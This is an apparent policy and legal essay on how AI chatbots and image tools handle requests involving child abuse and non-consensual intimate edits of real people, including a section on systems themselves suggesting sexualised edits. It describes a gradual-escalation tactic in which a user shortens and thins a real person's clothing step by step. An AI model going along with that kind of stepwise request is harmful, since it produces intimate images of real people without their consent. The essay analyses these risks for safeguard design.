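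Novelists write about child abuse for good reasons. English law on indecent images does not generally apply to prose, but some other laws do, including Canada's. OpenAI's models must refuse to write a sexual scene between a school pupil and a teacher, but may offer a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. This is a sensible form of partial compliance. The system can describe the child's silence at dinner, the mother's disbelief or the cross-examination at trial without sexual detail. It does not have to decide whether the user is really a novelist, because the answer would be suitable for anyone.

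A survivor who describes her abuse and asks how to report it has not requested any image. OpenAI's rules allow non-graphic accounts of abuse when people describe their own experiences, and the right response is to help her fully. The main risk is that a filter reacts to her words and mistakenly pauses her account, which could cut off her access when she most needs advice. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI keeps specialist support available during its 24-hour pauses, which should reduce that harm.

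A father who finds a fake nude of his daughter also needs help, but he may make matters worse by uploading the picture to ask whether it is real. The chatbot should tell him early not to upload or forward it, to note where he found it and who posted it, and to contact the police and a removal service. If he has already uploaded it, a US company will probably have to report the file. A reviewer should make sure the report includes his reason for sending it, and the chatbot should still answer him.

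A professional's purpose may matter legally, but a chatbot can't check credentials. A therapist might ask which treatments help people who are attracted to children, or a moderator might ask for warning signs of grooming. The chatbot can answer both questions no matter who asks, leaving out details that would mainly help an offender avoid detection.

Translation requests are harder to handle. OpenAI lets its models translate or classify most of the sensitive text users provide, and gives content moderation as one reason. The exception does not cover sexual content involving minors, so a moderator who receives an explicit message to a child in a language she can't read would not get a full translation. The model could still tell her, in neutral terms, that an adult appears to be soliciting a child. That is usually enough for her to escalate the case, though investigators will need the exact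 words.

Companies can verify professionals outside the conversation and give them wider access. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but mentions none for child safety. A similar scheme could serve moderators and clinicians, provided it covered only text and analysis and did not allow the generation of CSAM.

The last case begins with a lawful request. A user asks the system to put a friend in a summer dress, then to shorten the dress, then to make the fabric thinner. Each step may look harmless on its own, but the offence depends on what the user intentionally asked for, and the sequence is good evidence of that. The system should compare each new picture with the original photograph as well as the previous version, or it may treat a large change as a series of small ones. It should stop before the result becomes intimate, state the rule and refuse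 further edits of the same kind to that photograph. It can still help the user with unrelated requests. If the sequence suggests a determined attempt to get an intimate image, the company can send the whole conversation to a reviewer, who will learn much more from it than from the last prompt alone.

### When the system makes the offer

In the cases so far, the user proposed the content, but chatbots often end an answer by suggesting what to do next. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to brighten a photograph of his colleague. The chatbot does so and adds, "Would you like to see her in lingerie?", and the user types "yes".

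Under section 66F, a request includes "indicating agreement in response to an offer". If the user's prompts count as requests to the company, and the system's suggestion counts as the company's offer, his one-word reply could complete the offence, even if the system then refuses to make the picture. He might never have thought to ask if the software had not suggested it. This is an inference from the statute's wording, and no court appears to have considered it.

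The user would struggle to argue that he did not mean to ask, because he answered "yes" to a clear question. A prosecutor might drop the case or a court might reduce the sentence because the company's own product prompted him, but that would not obviously give him a defence.

The suggestion would also hurt the company, which could no longer argue that it had never offered to make fake nudes. Prosecutors could use the suggestion as evidence of what the company supplied the tool for, and an EU regulator could consider it when assessing how the company presented the system to users.

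A system should therefore never propose a sexualised edit of a real person, whether in conversation or through buttons, preset styles or suggested prompts. A company that bases its suggestions on what is popular needs to filter them, because during an episode like the one on X in January the most popular prompts would be the abusive ones. If a sexual mode accepts photographs of real people, a user who selects it and uploads a picture of his colleague may be "complying with conditions of an offer", much like a customer of a nudifier app. Restricting the mode to invented adults would remove most of that risk.

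Refusals need the same check because developers train models to suggest an alternative when refusing a request. After refusing to generate a nude of a real woman, the system can offer to change the background or create a landscape. If it offers to show her in underwear, it is suggesting a second unlawful request, because the result would still be an intimate image.
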